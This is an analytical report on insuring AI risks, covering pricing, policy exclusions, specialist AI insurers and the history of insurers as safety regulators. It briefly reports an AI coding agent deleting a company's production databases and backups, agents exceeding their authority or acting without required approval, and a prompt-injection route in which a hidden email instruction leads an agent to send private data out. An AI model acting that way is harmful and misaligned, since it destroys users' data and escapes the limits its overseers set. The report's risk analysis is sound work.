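Some of these failures are more serious than others. An insurer can reduce the maximum loss on one policy by setting a limit, although 1,000 policies with $10 million limits could still cost it $10 billion at once. It can also learn more about the risk by inspecting clients. The average loss is harder to deal with because generative AI is used for so many activities. CSIS's examples of errors and fraud involving AI range from C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot to $25 million for Arup, an engineering firm deceived by deepfakes of its executives. An insurer can't set a sensible premium by averaging those two figures.

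This suggests that generative AI is too broad a category to judge as a whole. A booking agent with a $500 spending limit might satisfy most of the criteria, while an agent that controls a power station might satisfy few. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts are subjective, and recommend that insurers start with small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data.

### Substitutes for past losses

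*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) proposes pricing insurance for AI agents by combining several kinds of evidence. Insurers would record what each agent does, check its safeguards, imagine how it might cause losses, estimate the cost of those losses from similar kinds of insurance, and map which clients depend on the same suppliers.

**Exposure measures** count something that should rise with the risk. Car insurers use miles driven. For an AI agent, Zhu recommends using the agent's permissions, such as moving money, changing records or controlling machinery, because a firm's revenue is a poor guide to the damage its agent could cause. An agent that only drafts emails for a clerk to approve would cost less to insure than one that sends them.

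The insurer needs an accurate inventory of what the agent can access, and the client can quickly make it out of date by giving the agent a new password. Exposure also doesn't show how often the agent will make mistakes. An insurer might know that an agent will make 7,000 bookings this year but have no idea how many will go wrong.

**Scenario and causal models** break an accident into steps and estimate each one. Suppose a vendor supplies its booking agent to 10,000 removal firms. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the vendor writes an update that makes the agent cancel strangers' rentals, and a 20 per cent chance that its tests miss the fault. If they do, 30 per cent of the firms each cause $60,000 of damage before someone stops the agent. That would cost $180 million once every 250 years on average, which adds $72 a year to each firm's expected loss.

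This method needs no past accidents and shows which step to improve, but errors in the estimates multiply. If each of the three percentages could be anywhere from half to double the insurer's guess, the answer could be anywhere from $9 to $576. The method also leaves out any accident the modellers don't think of. The US government's estimate of serious nuclear incidents came from a detailed causal model and proved far too low.

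Estimates of losses from a cyber catastrophe depend heavily on the scenario modelled. Trout lists American estimates that range from $23.8 billion in insured losses to $1.1 trillion in economic losses over five years. He thinks most of the difference comes from what the modellers were counting, and that the underlying disagreement may be no more than tenfold. Even a tenfold disagreement is a serious problem for an insurer setting a price.

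**Expert judgment** fills in the numbers that a model needs. It works best when experts make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Experts on rare AI disasters get almost no such feedback. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, cited by CSIS, the organisers acknowledged that most answers rested on opinion because insurers collect little data on how clients use AI.

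An insurer's estimate of the expected loss also depends on how it combines expert opinions. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a $10 million loss at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 5 per cent. Using the median, 0.5 per cent, gives an expected yearly loss of $50,000, while using the mean, 1.36 per cent, gives $136,000. Most of the difference comes from the expert who gave the 5 per cent estimate, and the insurer has no record of past predictions from which to judge that expert's accuracy.

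**Technical tests** measure the system itself. The Geneva Association (2026) describes a Munich Re policy that can pay when an AI model fails, even if no one brings a legal claim. Munich Re's experts examine the model and base the price on its error rate. If a model that screens loan applications makes 100 mistakes in 5,000 test cases, its error rate is very likely between 1.6 and 2.4 per cent. That range is narrow enough to set a price if the test cases resemble real applications and the insurer knows what a mistake costs.

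Tests are weak evidence about rare disasters, and they also require access to the model. CSIS notes that the US government used export controls in 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models. An insurer that can't use a restricted model must rely on what its developer or the government chooses to publish. This lack of access can matter even to insurers whose clients don't use the model. For example, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws may change the chance of a break-in at every company with a cyber policy.

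Many of these gaps would shrink if insurers pooled what they know. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI agent cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on incident data, catastrophe models and standards. Zhu also proposes the cheaper step of giving AI claims their own codes from the start. If insurers file the first claims under general headings such as "cyber", they won't be able to find those claims when they need to calculate a price.

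### Charging too much and charging too little

When insurers overcharge for ambiguity, they worsen adverse selection, because careful firms are the first to find the price too high. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 businesses, those that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered a serious failure were the most interested in insurance. This may reflect adverse selection, but heavy users also have more to insure. More than two-thirds of all respondents said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for AI cover, but that doesn't show they would pay 50 per cent more.

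High prices also keep a market ignorant. An insurer with few clients sees few claims, so it has no evidence for lowering its price.

Competition can also lead insurers to charge too little. Suppose three insurers estimate a client's expected annual loss at $60,000, $100,000 and $140,000, and the true figure is $100,000. If each bids its own estimate, the client will choose the cheapest, and that insurer will lose $40,000 a year on average. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gives insurers another good reason to add a charge for ambiguity, but an insurer that is confident in its low estimate won't see the need.

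Some insurers may underprice on purpose, to win clients and learn from their claims. Suppose an insurer sells 200 policies a year, each with a $1 million limit and a 1 per cent chance of a full claim. The expected loss is $10,000 per policy, but the insurer charges $8,000. After three years it has lost $1.2 million on average, before expenses, and has probably seen about six claims. Six claims are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.2 per cent. This information is useful, but not nearly enough to price each client separately.

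Trout expects competing insurers to make only a modest effort to estimate AI risks in advance and otherwise to wait and see. Annual renewal makes waiting less dangerous because insurers can adjust their prices each year. Waiting is reasonable for frequent, small losses, where pricing mistakes cost little and soon show up, but the price of covering a once-in-a-century disaster could be far too low for decades before anyone noticed. Trout also fears a race to the bottom if the law makes companies buy insurance but lets financially weak insurers sell it. An insurer that might not survive a disaster has less reason to charge for that risk.

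### Known and unforeseen risks

Trout argues that insurers competently price "known unknowns" (risks they recognise but cannot measure well) but fail badly with "unknown unknowns" (risks they have not considered at all).

His evidence comes from four kinds of catastrophe. Cyber insurers paid about $3 billion for the NotPetya attack in 2017, but their average loss ratio that year was only 32.4 per cent. Life insurers, who routinely model epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19. Nuclear insurers have made steady profits. But COVID-19 caused heavy losses on policies covering businesses' lost income, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 happened when insurers generally included terrorism cover at no extra charge.

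The distinction is useful, but some of these cases fit it badly. Many property insurers foresaw pandemics and thought they had excluded them, but courts disagreed, so the insurers' mistake was in the wording. American insurers also knew about terrorism before 2001, but they charged nothing for covering it, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Cyber insurers' losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. A critic could say that insurers had underpriced extortion by hackers, which was already a familiar crime. The theory could never be shown to be wrong if every risk that insurers lose money on counts as unforeseen.

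Profit also does not reliably indicate good pricing. By Trout's own standard, a loss ratio of 32.4 per cent suggests that cyber insurance was too expensive in 2017. He acknowledges that limits and exclusions protected cyber insurers from the worst losses, and that limits also protected nuclear insurers from their worst losses.

Another weakness of the nuclear estimate that turned out to be about right is that researchers inferred it from the premiums insurers charged. Unless the researchers removed every charge for capital and ambiguity, the estimate overstates how likely the insurers thought serious incidents were, and its accuracy may partly reflect their caution in setting prices.

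Trout's claim is therefore well supported for recognised risks with moderate losses and firm limits, which would include many mistakes by AI agents. The evidence is much thinner for disasters. It also mostly concerns whether insurers charged enough in total, which they can do while charging their safest and most dangerous clients the same.

### What a safer client saves

Trout accepts that insurers will have trouble telling one AI developer's technology from another's, and may base premiums on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. He argues that this would still do some good, because a developer whose premiums rise as its product spreads has a reason to expand less recklessly. But its premiums would be the same whether or not it made the product safer.

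Even an insurer that looks more closely may offer little reward for safety. Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few large ones might cover an AI developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. At 8 per cent, a $300 million policy would cost $24 million a year. If the developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion accident, the insurer's expected loss is only $3 million. Expenses, capital and ambiguity account for the other $21 million.

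The $20 million precaution from the earlier example halves the chance of that accident. If the insurer fully accepts this and passes on the whole fall in its expected loss, the premium drops by $1.5 million, or about 6 per cent. Society gains $50 million a year from the precaution, but the premium falls by much less because the policy covers only 3 per cent of the harm.

An insurer that always charged eight times the expected loss would cut the premium by $12 million, but only if it believed that the risk had halved. Even then, the cut would be less than the cost of the precaution.

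The developer could save more by reducing the insurer's uncertainty than by reducing the risk. Suppose outside experts examine its systems and confirm the insurer's guess of 1 per cent, and the insurer then lowers its price from 8 to 5 per cent of the limit. The developer saves $9 million a year, six times the $1.5 million it would have saved by halving the risk, although its systems are no safer.

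## What AI insurance covers in 2026 and what it rewards

Most insurers still sell ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Many have obtained permission to exclude it, and a few sell cover made for AI, usually after testing the system or examining how the client uses it.

A company's reason to be careful depends on which of these it has. Suppose the removal firm's booking agent has a 20 per cent chance each year of causing $60,000 of damage to a stranger's furniture, and a clerk who approves cancellations would cut the chance to 8 per cent. Each year the clerk would cost $4,000 and prevent an average of $7,200 of harm, so society gains if the firm pays for the clerk.

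### Silent cover

Silent cover is cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes, and that the insurer has usually not priced. Under such a policy, the removal firm pays its $25,000 deductible and the insurer pays the other $35,000. On average, the clerk saves the firm only $3,000 a year, which is less than the clerk costs. The clerk also saves the insurer $4,200 a year, but the insurer never asked about the agent and so has no reason to lower the premium.

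The insurer is also losing money without knowing it. If the firm has no clerk, the agent costs the insurer an average of $7,000 a year, more than the whole $6,000 premium. The insurer based that premium on removal firms whose staff made the bookings.

A firm that doubts its insurer will pay regains some of the incentive to invest in safety. If it sees a 25 per cent chance that the insurer will refuse the claim, the clerk saves it $4,050 a year, just enough to justify the cost. But the chance of refusal depends mostly on the wording of the policy and the lawsuit, so this doubt doesn't reward careful firms in particular.

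Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports an estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, mostly in cyber, general liability, technology errors and omissions, and directors and officers policies. The figure comes from Trout, Koyejo and colleagues' *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's founders and Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon co-wrote it. Kalinich's involvement may explain why Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* credits the figure to Aon and applies it to insured AI risks in general.

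AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it gains if businesses and insurers lose faith in ordinary policies. Aon earns money by arranging cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. According to Rosanes, the study acknowledged this criticism but found that existing policy wording was already causing uncertainty for insurers and clients.

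The exact percentage deserves little weight, because insurers collect so little information about how their clients use AI. The general claim is more believable, since specialist AI policies are new and few, while almost every business has ordinary ones. A report by the broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla, described by Carrier Management, found that general liability insurers do not model, underwrite or price AI risks. Armilla has an interest in this finding because it sells specialist AI policies, but a large insurer could easily contradict the finding by showing its prices.

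### The exclusion forms

Many American insurers use standard wording written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Carrier Management gives Verisk's descriptions of them and describes a broader exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley.

| Exclusion | What it removes | Effect on the claim for ruined furniture |
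|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI | Probably removes the firm's cover |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury, such as libel | None |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in cover for products and completed work | Probably none, but could matter to a company selling AI products |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims involving AI under directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies | Could remove cover if the lawsuit alleges a professional mistake |

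It is debatable whether the generative AI exclusions in the ISO forms apply to agents. An insurer would argue that the booking agent runs on a generative model, so the damage arose from generative AI. The firm could reply that cancelling a rental doesn't generate anything. Verisk is considering more optional exclusions, including one for AI agents that could settle the question in insurers' favour.

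Berkley's exclusion is much broader. CSIS quotes it as barring claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant may lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleges that AI played a part. It also bars claims over a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, and over the company's policies and procedures for using AI. A company could write careful rules for its AI agents and still have no cover for a claim that the rules were inadequate.

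### Permission and use

State insurance commissioners approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers, including Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway, filed for such exclusions in 2026.

These figures count permissions to use exclusions, not policies that contain them. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion, and a spokesman said the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically, as many insurers do. Some of the filings may therefore not be evidence of what an insurer intends. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were using them.

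Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that she expected insurers to adopt some form of AI exclusion quickly. But she also said that an insurer with a broad exclusion may lose clients to competitors without one, because nearly every business now uses AI, and that some insurers would rather charge extra for the risk. Courts have not yet tested the blanket exclusions, according to National Law Review.

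Brokers are also pressing insurers not to exclude AI. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance brokerage of Marsh, the world's largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would increase disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposed such an exclusion. Marsh works for the buyers, so it has an interest in broad cover, but it places enough business to make the threat serious. Studer accepted that AI agents create some new risks that insurers, brokers and clients will have to work out together.

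A table reproduced by CSIS also makes insurers' retreat from AI risks look further advanced than it is. It sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of corporate insurance, and lists coverage as available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for nine and excluded for 90. But many of those 90 were never covered for anyone. An employment policy, for example, would not pay for patent infringement even if no AI had been involved.

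Insurers can also narrow cover without an exclusion. Fenwick warns that they may revise a policy's definitions or basic terms, and that the client may find out only after making a claim. Some insurers set a sublimit, a lower maximum for one kind of loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim.

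The same article describes a loss that cyber insurance might not cover, even without an exclusion or a sublimit. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS, along with the backups, in nine seconds. Cyber policies are usually written with an intruder in mind, but the agent used valid credentials. Leading cyber insurers have added wording confirming cover for break-ins and frauds carried out with AI, so the same policy may cover damage done by a criminal's AI but not by the client's own agent.

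### What an exclusion does to care

If the removal firm's insurer excludes AI, the firm must pay the family the whole $60,000. The clerk now saves it $7,200 a year, so a firm that can afford the loss will hire one. Because the firm keeps the entire saving, it only has to believe that the clerk works, without proving it to anyone.

An exclusion will not make a firm with $20,000 in assets behave any better. The firm cannot lose more than $20,000 with or without insurance, so hiring the clerk saves it $2,400 a year either way. The exclusion mainly hurts the family, who can collect at most $20,000 from the firm instead of getting at least the insurer's $35,000. In this example, an exclusion gives a firm reason to hire the clerk only if the firm has more than about $33,000 to lose.

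| The removal firm's position | Yearly saving from the clerk | Worth $4,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Silent cover, ample assets | $3,000 | No |
| AI excluded, ample assets | $7,200 | Yes |
| AI excluded, $20,000 in assets | $2,400 | No |
| Priced cover, insurer credits half of its own saving | $5,100 | Yes |

An AI exclusion has side effects even when the firm can pay for losses itself. An insurer that excludes AI stops seeing AI claims, so it learns nothing that would help it price the risk later. The exclusion also gives the firm a reason to keep poor records. If its logs show that an AI agent cancelled a rental, the firm loses its cover, but without them it may be able to call the cancellation a clerk's mistake. Good logs are among the first things a court or an insurer selling AI cover would want to see.

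The last row of the table shows why priced cover is attractive in principle. The insurer saves $4,200 a year when the firm hires the clerk. Hiring is worthwhile for the firm if the insurer cuts its premium by at least $1,000, or 24 per cent of that saving, so passing on half is more than enough. The firm also avoids the risk of a sudden $60,000 loss, and the family can expect to be paid.

### Whether exclusions slow the use of AI

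CSIS argues that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI because, for many businesses, an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. It compares this to 2012, when the United States and its European allies sharply cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers the liability insurance that most large oil terminals required for docking. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, similarly told the Financial Times that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies.

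The argument is strongest for useful agents at small firms. Suppose the booking agent saves the removal firm $10,000 a year in staff time and costs $8,800 a year, made up of $4,000 for the clerk and $4,800 in expected damage. The firm gains $1,200 a year on average, but without insurance it runs an 8 per cent risk each year of a $60,000 bill. A cautious owner may well turn down the agent because of that risk. Fairly priced insurance would remove most of the financial risk.

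But exclusions also prevent some adoption whose expected damage exceeds its benefits. If the agent saved only $7,000 a year, the firm would still use it without a clerk under silent cover, because the firm's own expected loss is just $5,000. An exclusion would make the firm give up the agent, and society would be better off because the total expected damage is $12,000.

The shipping comparison is also imperfect because a port can turn away an uninsured tanker, whereas nobody checks the removal firm's policy before its agent makes a booking. Some large customers ask suppliers for proof of insurance, but a general liability certificate may not show an AI exclusion. Since software companies now build AI into ordinary products, many firms may keep using it without insurance. Adoption would then slow little, and more victims would go uncompensated.

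CSIS's claim is mostly a forecast about policies that insurers have yet to renew. According to CSIS, businesses took up generative AI faster than any earlier technology. They did so while their cover was uncertain, although many probably assumed that their policies would pay. The claim would have much better support if adoption fell among firms whose insurers excluded AI, compared with similar firms whose insurers did not.

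### Cover that depends on a test

Specialist insurers ask about a company's AI before they sell it a policy. Phil Dawson of Armilla, quoted in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), recalled a commercial property company that tried to insure its AI agent as an ordinary employee but ended up with a special policy.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats from AI with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Specialist insurers concentrate on different failures. Munich Re, for example, emphasises declining model performance, and Armilla emphasises false output and wider liability. The comparison relies largely on public material such as product pages, and it counts a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing names it. The paper therefore treats its count as an upper bound on the cover available.

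| Insurer | What it examines | Limit | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model's error rate | Up to $50 million | Errors within the agreed rate |
| Armilla | The model's weaknesses and the client's risk management | $25 million or more | Declines medical diagnosis and mental health uses |
| AIUC | The agent's behaviour in simulated attacks, and the vendor's controls | Reportedly up to $50 million | The certificate covers only the agent that the vendor submits |
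| Cowbell | What the client's agents may do, how they perform and who supervises them | Not announced | Full exclusions not announced |

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. For example, a vendor might promise a bank that its loan-screening model will make mistakes in no more than 3 per cent of cases. If the rate rises to 5 per cent because applicants have changed since the vendor trained the model, the policy pays towards the cost of the extra mistakes. Michael von Gablenz, who heads Munich Re's AI insurance, says that no technical method can eliminate the risk of error, so the policy covers the risk that remains after the vendor has done its best.

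This is the clearest link between safety and price in the market, because a model with fewer errors should cost less to insure. The link holds only for errors that are common enough for insurers to count.

Armilla's liability policy pays for harm from a model's mistakes or an agent's actions. Chaucer and Armilla sell it alongside Chaucer's cyber and technology cover, with separate limits and pre-agreed rules for dividing a loss that involves both (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026). This should prevent some of the disputes that arise under silent cover. But the uses Armilla declines to cover, such as mental health chatbots, are ones where care matters a great deal. The developer of such a chatbot cannot earn cover by making it safer, so Armilla's tests have the same effect as an exclusion.

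### AIUC's standard and audit

AIUC combines a safety standard, an audit and an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend directly on the audit. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was more tentative in an interview for Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). He said that systems that pass the audit could get better terms, and compared the standard to airbags, which earn drivers a discount. The newsletter Why You Should Join reported the $50 million limit.

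ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks based on real failures, and ElevenLabs' customers have deployed more than three million voice agents.

Even a perfect score would not rule out many failures at that scale. By the rule of three, 5,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of six in 10,000. If each of the three million agents had one conversation a day, that could mean 1,800 failures a day. Real callers are rarely as hostile as a simulated attacker, so the true number is probably much lower, but the test doesn't show how much lower.

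Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, is concerned that the vendor chooses which agent to certify, which tools and data the audit includes, and which accredited firm does the audit. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave inflated ratings.

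AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if they certified dangerous agents. Rating agencies had no such stake, so the reply is partly convincing, but how convincing depends on AIUC's share of the losses. AIUC has backing from the Lloyd's of London insurance market and mentions other insurers offering the cover in its own announcement, so those insurers presumably bear part of the losses. If AIUC earned most of its money from audits and commissions, it could profit from a lenient audit even when the policy lost money. The other insurers would then need to check the audits themselves.

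Certification may also reward safety by helping vendors win customers. Zeltser thinks the best reason for a vendor to seek AIUC-1 is that its customers ask for it. For a vendor such as ElevenLabs, one large contract could easily be worth more than any saving on the premium. But a customer who looks only for the certificate doesn't reward a vendor for being safer than the standard requires.

### Cowbell's policy for small businesses

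From 1 January 2027, Cowbell will sell AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized American businesses, such as the removal firm. The policy pays after an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing unsafe output, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

The policy can cover the client's own losses and claims from other people. The client's losses include the cost of investigating the incident, money that an agent paid out by mistake, and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop. The policy may also pay punitive damages where the law allows. If courts adopted Weil's proposal for near misses, such coverage would shift part of the penalty from the company to its insurer.

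A basic precaution would have prevented some of the incidents that Cowbell describes. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps starting more agents when the client's spending controls are too weak to stop the charges. In another example, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates and no human reviews them. Insuring these losses creates moral hazard unless Cowbell charges more to clients that lack such precautions.

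Cowbell therefore scores each client on three factors: whether the client knows which AI systems it is running and can interrupt or reverse their decisions, how reliably those systems perform and resist manipulation, and whether the client documents and enforces its rules. Cowbell can collect some of this information automatically through software connected to the client's AI systems, so the score can change when the client gives an agent new powers. Having a clerk review each cancellation before it takes effect should improve the removal firm's score.

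As Zhu recommends, the score depends partly on what an agent is allowed to do. But Cowbell describes the factors without giving any figures that link a score to a premium, or a better score to fewer losses. State regulators also have less control over this policy than over most because Cowbell sells it on a non-admitted basis, which generally means they do not approve the wording or prices in advance.

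### Evidence that the tests pay off

None of the four insurers appears to have published what clients with different test results pay for the same cover, or data showing that clients with better results have fewer claims. The public evidence consists of the insurers' descriptions of how they set prices. A vendor deciding whether to spend $1 million on safety cannot yet look up how much that would lower its premium.

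Good evidence on whether well-tested clients make fewer claims will take time to collect. If 4 per cent of ordinary clients and 2 per cent of well-tested ones made a claim each year, an insurer would need about 1,140 policy-years in each group to detect the difference reliably. An insurer that covers only certified agents has no comparison group. Cowbell may be better placed to detect a difference, as long as it insures clients with a wide range of scores and keeps the scores it gave them.

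Insurers could reward some precautions without waiting for claims. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", security researchers' term for an agent that can read private data, take in material from strangers and send messages outside the company. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email, and the agent may follow it and send the data out. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this route. Leung and colleagues argue that controls should come before cover for this risk, and an insurer can check for them by reading the agent's list of permissions.

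### The largest developers

The companies that build the most advanced models have ordinary corporate insurance, but their potential liabilities far exceed what that insurance covers. OpenAI has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, arranged by Aon, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited by CSIS. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which is five times OpenAI's reported cover.

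George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Lewin-Smith has an interest in saying so because he would like to fill the gap, but Kalinich of Aon also says that the industry lacks the capacity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a severe AI event that would cause about $100 billion in direct losses, more than 300 times OpenAI's cover.

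A rich developer with little insurance keeps most of its incentive to be careful. If a developer with $300 million of cover caused a $10 billion accident and could pay for it, it would bear 97 per cent of the cost itself. A premium discount would add very little to that incentive. The incentive is weaker for developers that could not pay, and for accidents large enough to bankrupt any developer.

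Developers have also chosen which risks to keep. CSIS reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect business customers against claims that the AI infringed someone's intellectual property. This gives the developers a strong reason to prevent copyright claims, which are already common and whose cost is fairly easy to estimate. They make no similar promise for injuries, discrimination or the actions of autonomous agents. Their contracts usually cap what customers can recover for these newer risks, so customers bear more of them.

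OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. CSIS points out that a captive does not add to the insurance available, because the money still comes from the parent company. For the same reason, it does not weaken the parent's incentive to prevent accidents. But no outsider inspects the technology unless the captive buys its own insurance from a company that requires an inspection.

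That inspection may be worth more to a developer than the payout. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell policies to large AI companies partly to reassure investors and regulators. Even a small policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and put money on it. Kvist told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to go public were drawing more attention to gaps in insurance. Companies that go public in the United States must disclose their material risks, which can include such gaps. But these disclosures commonly include a general warning that insurance may not cover every loss, which would not tell an investor which developer is safer.

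Insurance could even discourage developers from finding problems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurance could strengthen a voluntary safety agreement. An insurer could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives who were sued over a safety problem that staff had already reported internally under the agreement. Executives would then have a personal reason to fix any problem that reached them, but also a reason to prefer that nobody wrote it down.

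## Where insurers have reduced harm and where they have not

Specialist AI insurers are too new to have shown that their tests and prices make clients safer. Older insurance markets provide more evidence, but scholars disagree about what it proves.

### The dispute over insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers can sometimes regulate dangerous conduct better than governments. A condensed version published by the Cato Institute explains insurers' incentive to reduce accidents. An insurer keeps the premiums it does not pay out in claims, so it gains from every accident a client avoids. If it finds a cheap precaution, it can also require clients to take it, charge less than its rivals and win their customers. Government inspectors usually earn the same whether or not accidents fall.

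Insurers can inspect a client's premises, train its staff, write safety codes and refuse to pay claims if the client lied on its application. But their most basic tool is the premium. Suppose sprinklers would take $5,000 a year off a factory's premium. A factory that can run them for $3,000 a year will install them, but one that would spend $8,000 will not. A law requiring sprinklers everywhere would make both factories install them. The discount is better than the law if sprinklers really do prevent $5,000 in losses a year, so the insurer needs to know how much they prevent.

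Insurers may also consider benefits that their clients ignore. LoJack is a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter makes stealing any car riskier. An owner has little reason to pay for protecting the neighbours' cars, but an insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to. Insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for LoJack.

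Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that such hopes are over-optimistic. Insurance makes clients less careful, and in their view most of what insurers do about it only limits this effect. They also point out that rivals can benefit from an insurer's safety work. Suppose an insurer spends $150,000 on making a client's factory safer, which prevents $100,000 of claims a year for ten years, or $1 million in total. If a rival sees the lower claims and takes the client after one year, the first insurer loses $50,000.

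Trout proposes a test of which side is right about a particular market. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer prevents more harm than moral hazard adds. Suppose a company has ten accidents a year when uninsured, but takes less care once insured and has 13. If the insurer's inspections then prevent five, the company has eight accidents, and insurance has reduced harm. If they prevent only one, the company has 12, and insurance has increased harm even though the inspections prevented an accident.

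Insurers can therefore improve matters only where companies were taking too little care to begin with. Trout lists limited assets, competition and overconfidence among the reasons companies take too little care. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in the answer, although he says he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

In the example, a study that compared inspected clients with uninspected ones would measure the fall from 13 accidents to eight. It couldn't show whether the clients would have had ten accidents without any insurance. Most of the careful studies make this kind of comparison.

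### Fires and boilers

The oldest successes are the least well measured. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped to found the Philadelphia Contributionship, a fire insurer owned by its policyholders (a mutual). Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. But a strict insurer changes its clients' behaviour only if they can't easily find a more lenient one. The Contributionship later refused to insure houses with trees in front, because trees got in the way of firefighters, and in 1784 a rival mutual opened that insured these houses.

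Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, installed fire pumps and other protection and asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused because it charged all such mills the same rate. In the earlier model, v is the share of a risk reduction that the premium reflects, and here it was zero. In 1835 Allen and other mill owners set up the first factory mutual, which inspected mills and insured only those that met its standards.

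Factory mutuals later promoted automatic sprinklers. A sprinkler opens when the heat of a fire melts its seal, so it works even at night when nobody is in the building. An inspector can count the sprinklers and test the water supply, which makes sprinklers a good precaution for an insurer to reward. But the mill owners who joined already cared about fire safety, so low losses among members don't show how many fires the mutuals prevented.

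The same problem affects the record of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions were a common cause of death. Its inspectors checked each boiler for corroded plates and faulty valves before the company would insure it.

Suppose 900 of a city's 1,000 boilers are sound, with a 0.5 per cent chance of exploding each year, and 100 are badly corroded, with a 5 per cent chance. An insurer inspects them all and insures only the sound ones. Insured boilers now explode a tenth as often as uninsured ones because the insurer refused the dangerous ones. The inspections prevent explosions only if the owners of the refused boilers repair them or shut them down. Historically, many owners surely did, since few people would knowingly work beside a dangerous boiler. But steel was improving at the same time, and states began writing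 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code into law after it was issued in 1915, so it is hard to separate the insurers' share of the improvement in safety.

Broader historical claims need even more caution. American road deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million miles in 1921 to about five in 1960, a year after insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute's crash tests and its lobbying for airbags probably helped with the later fall to about 1.5, as did seat belt laws, better roads and less drunk driving. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, but most of that fall had happened by 1960.

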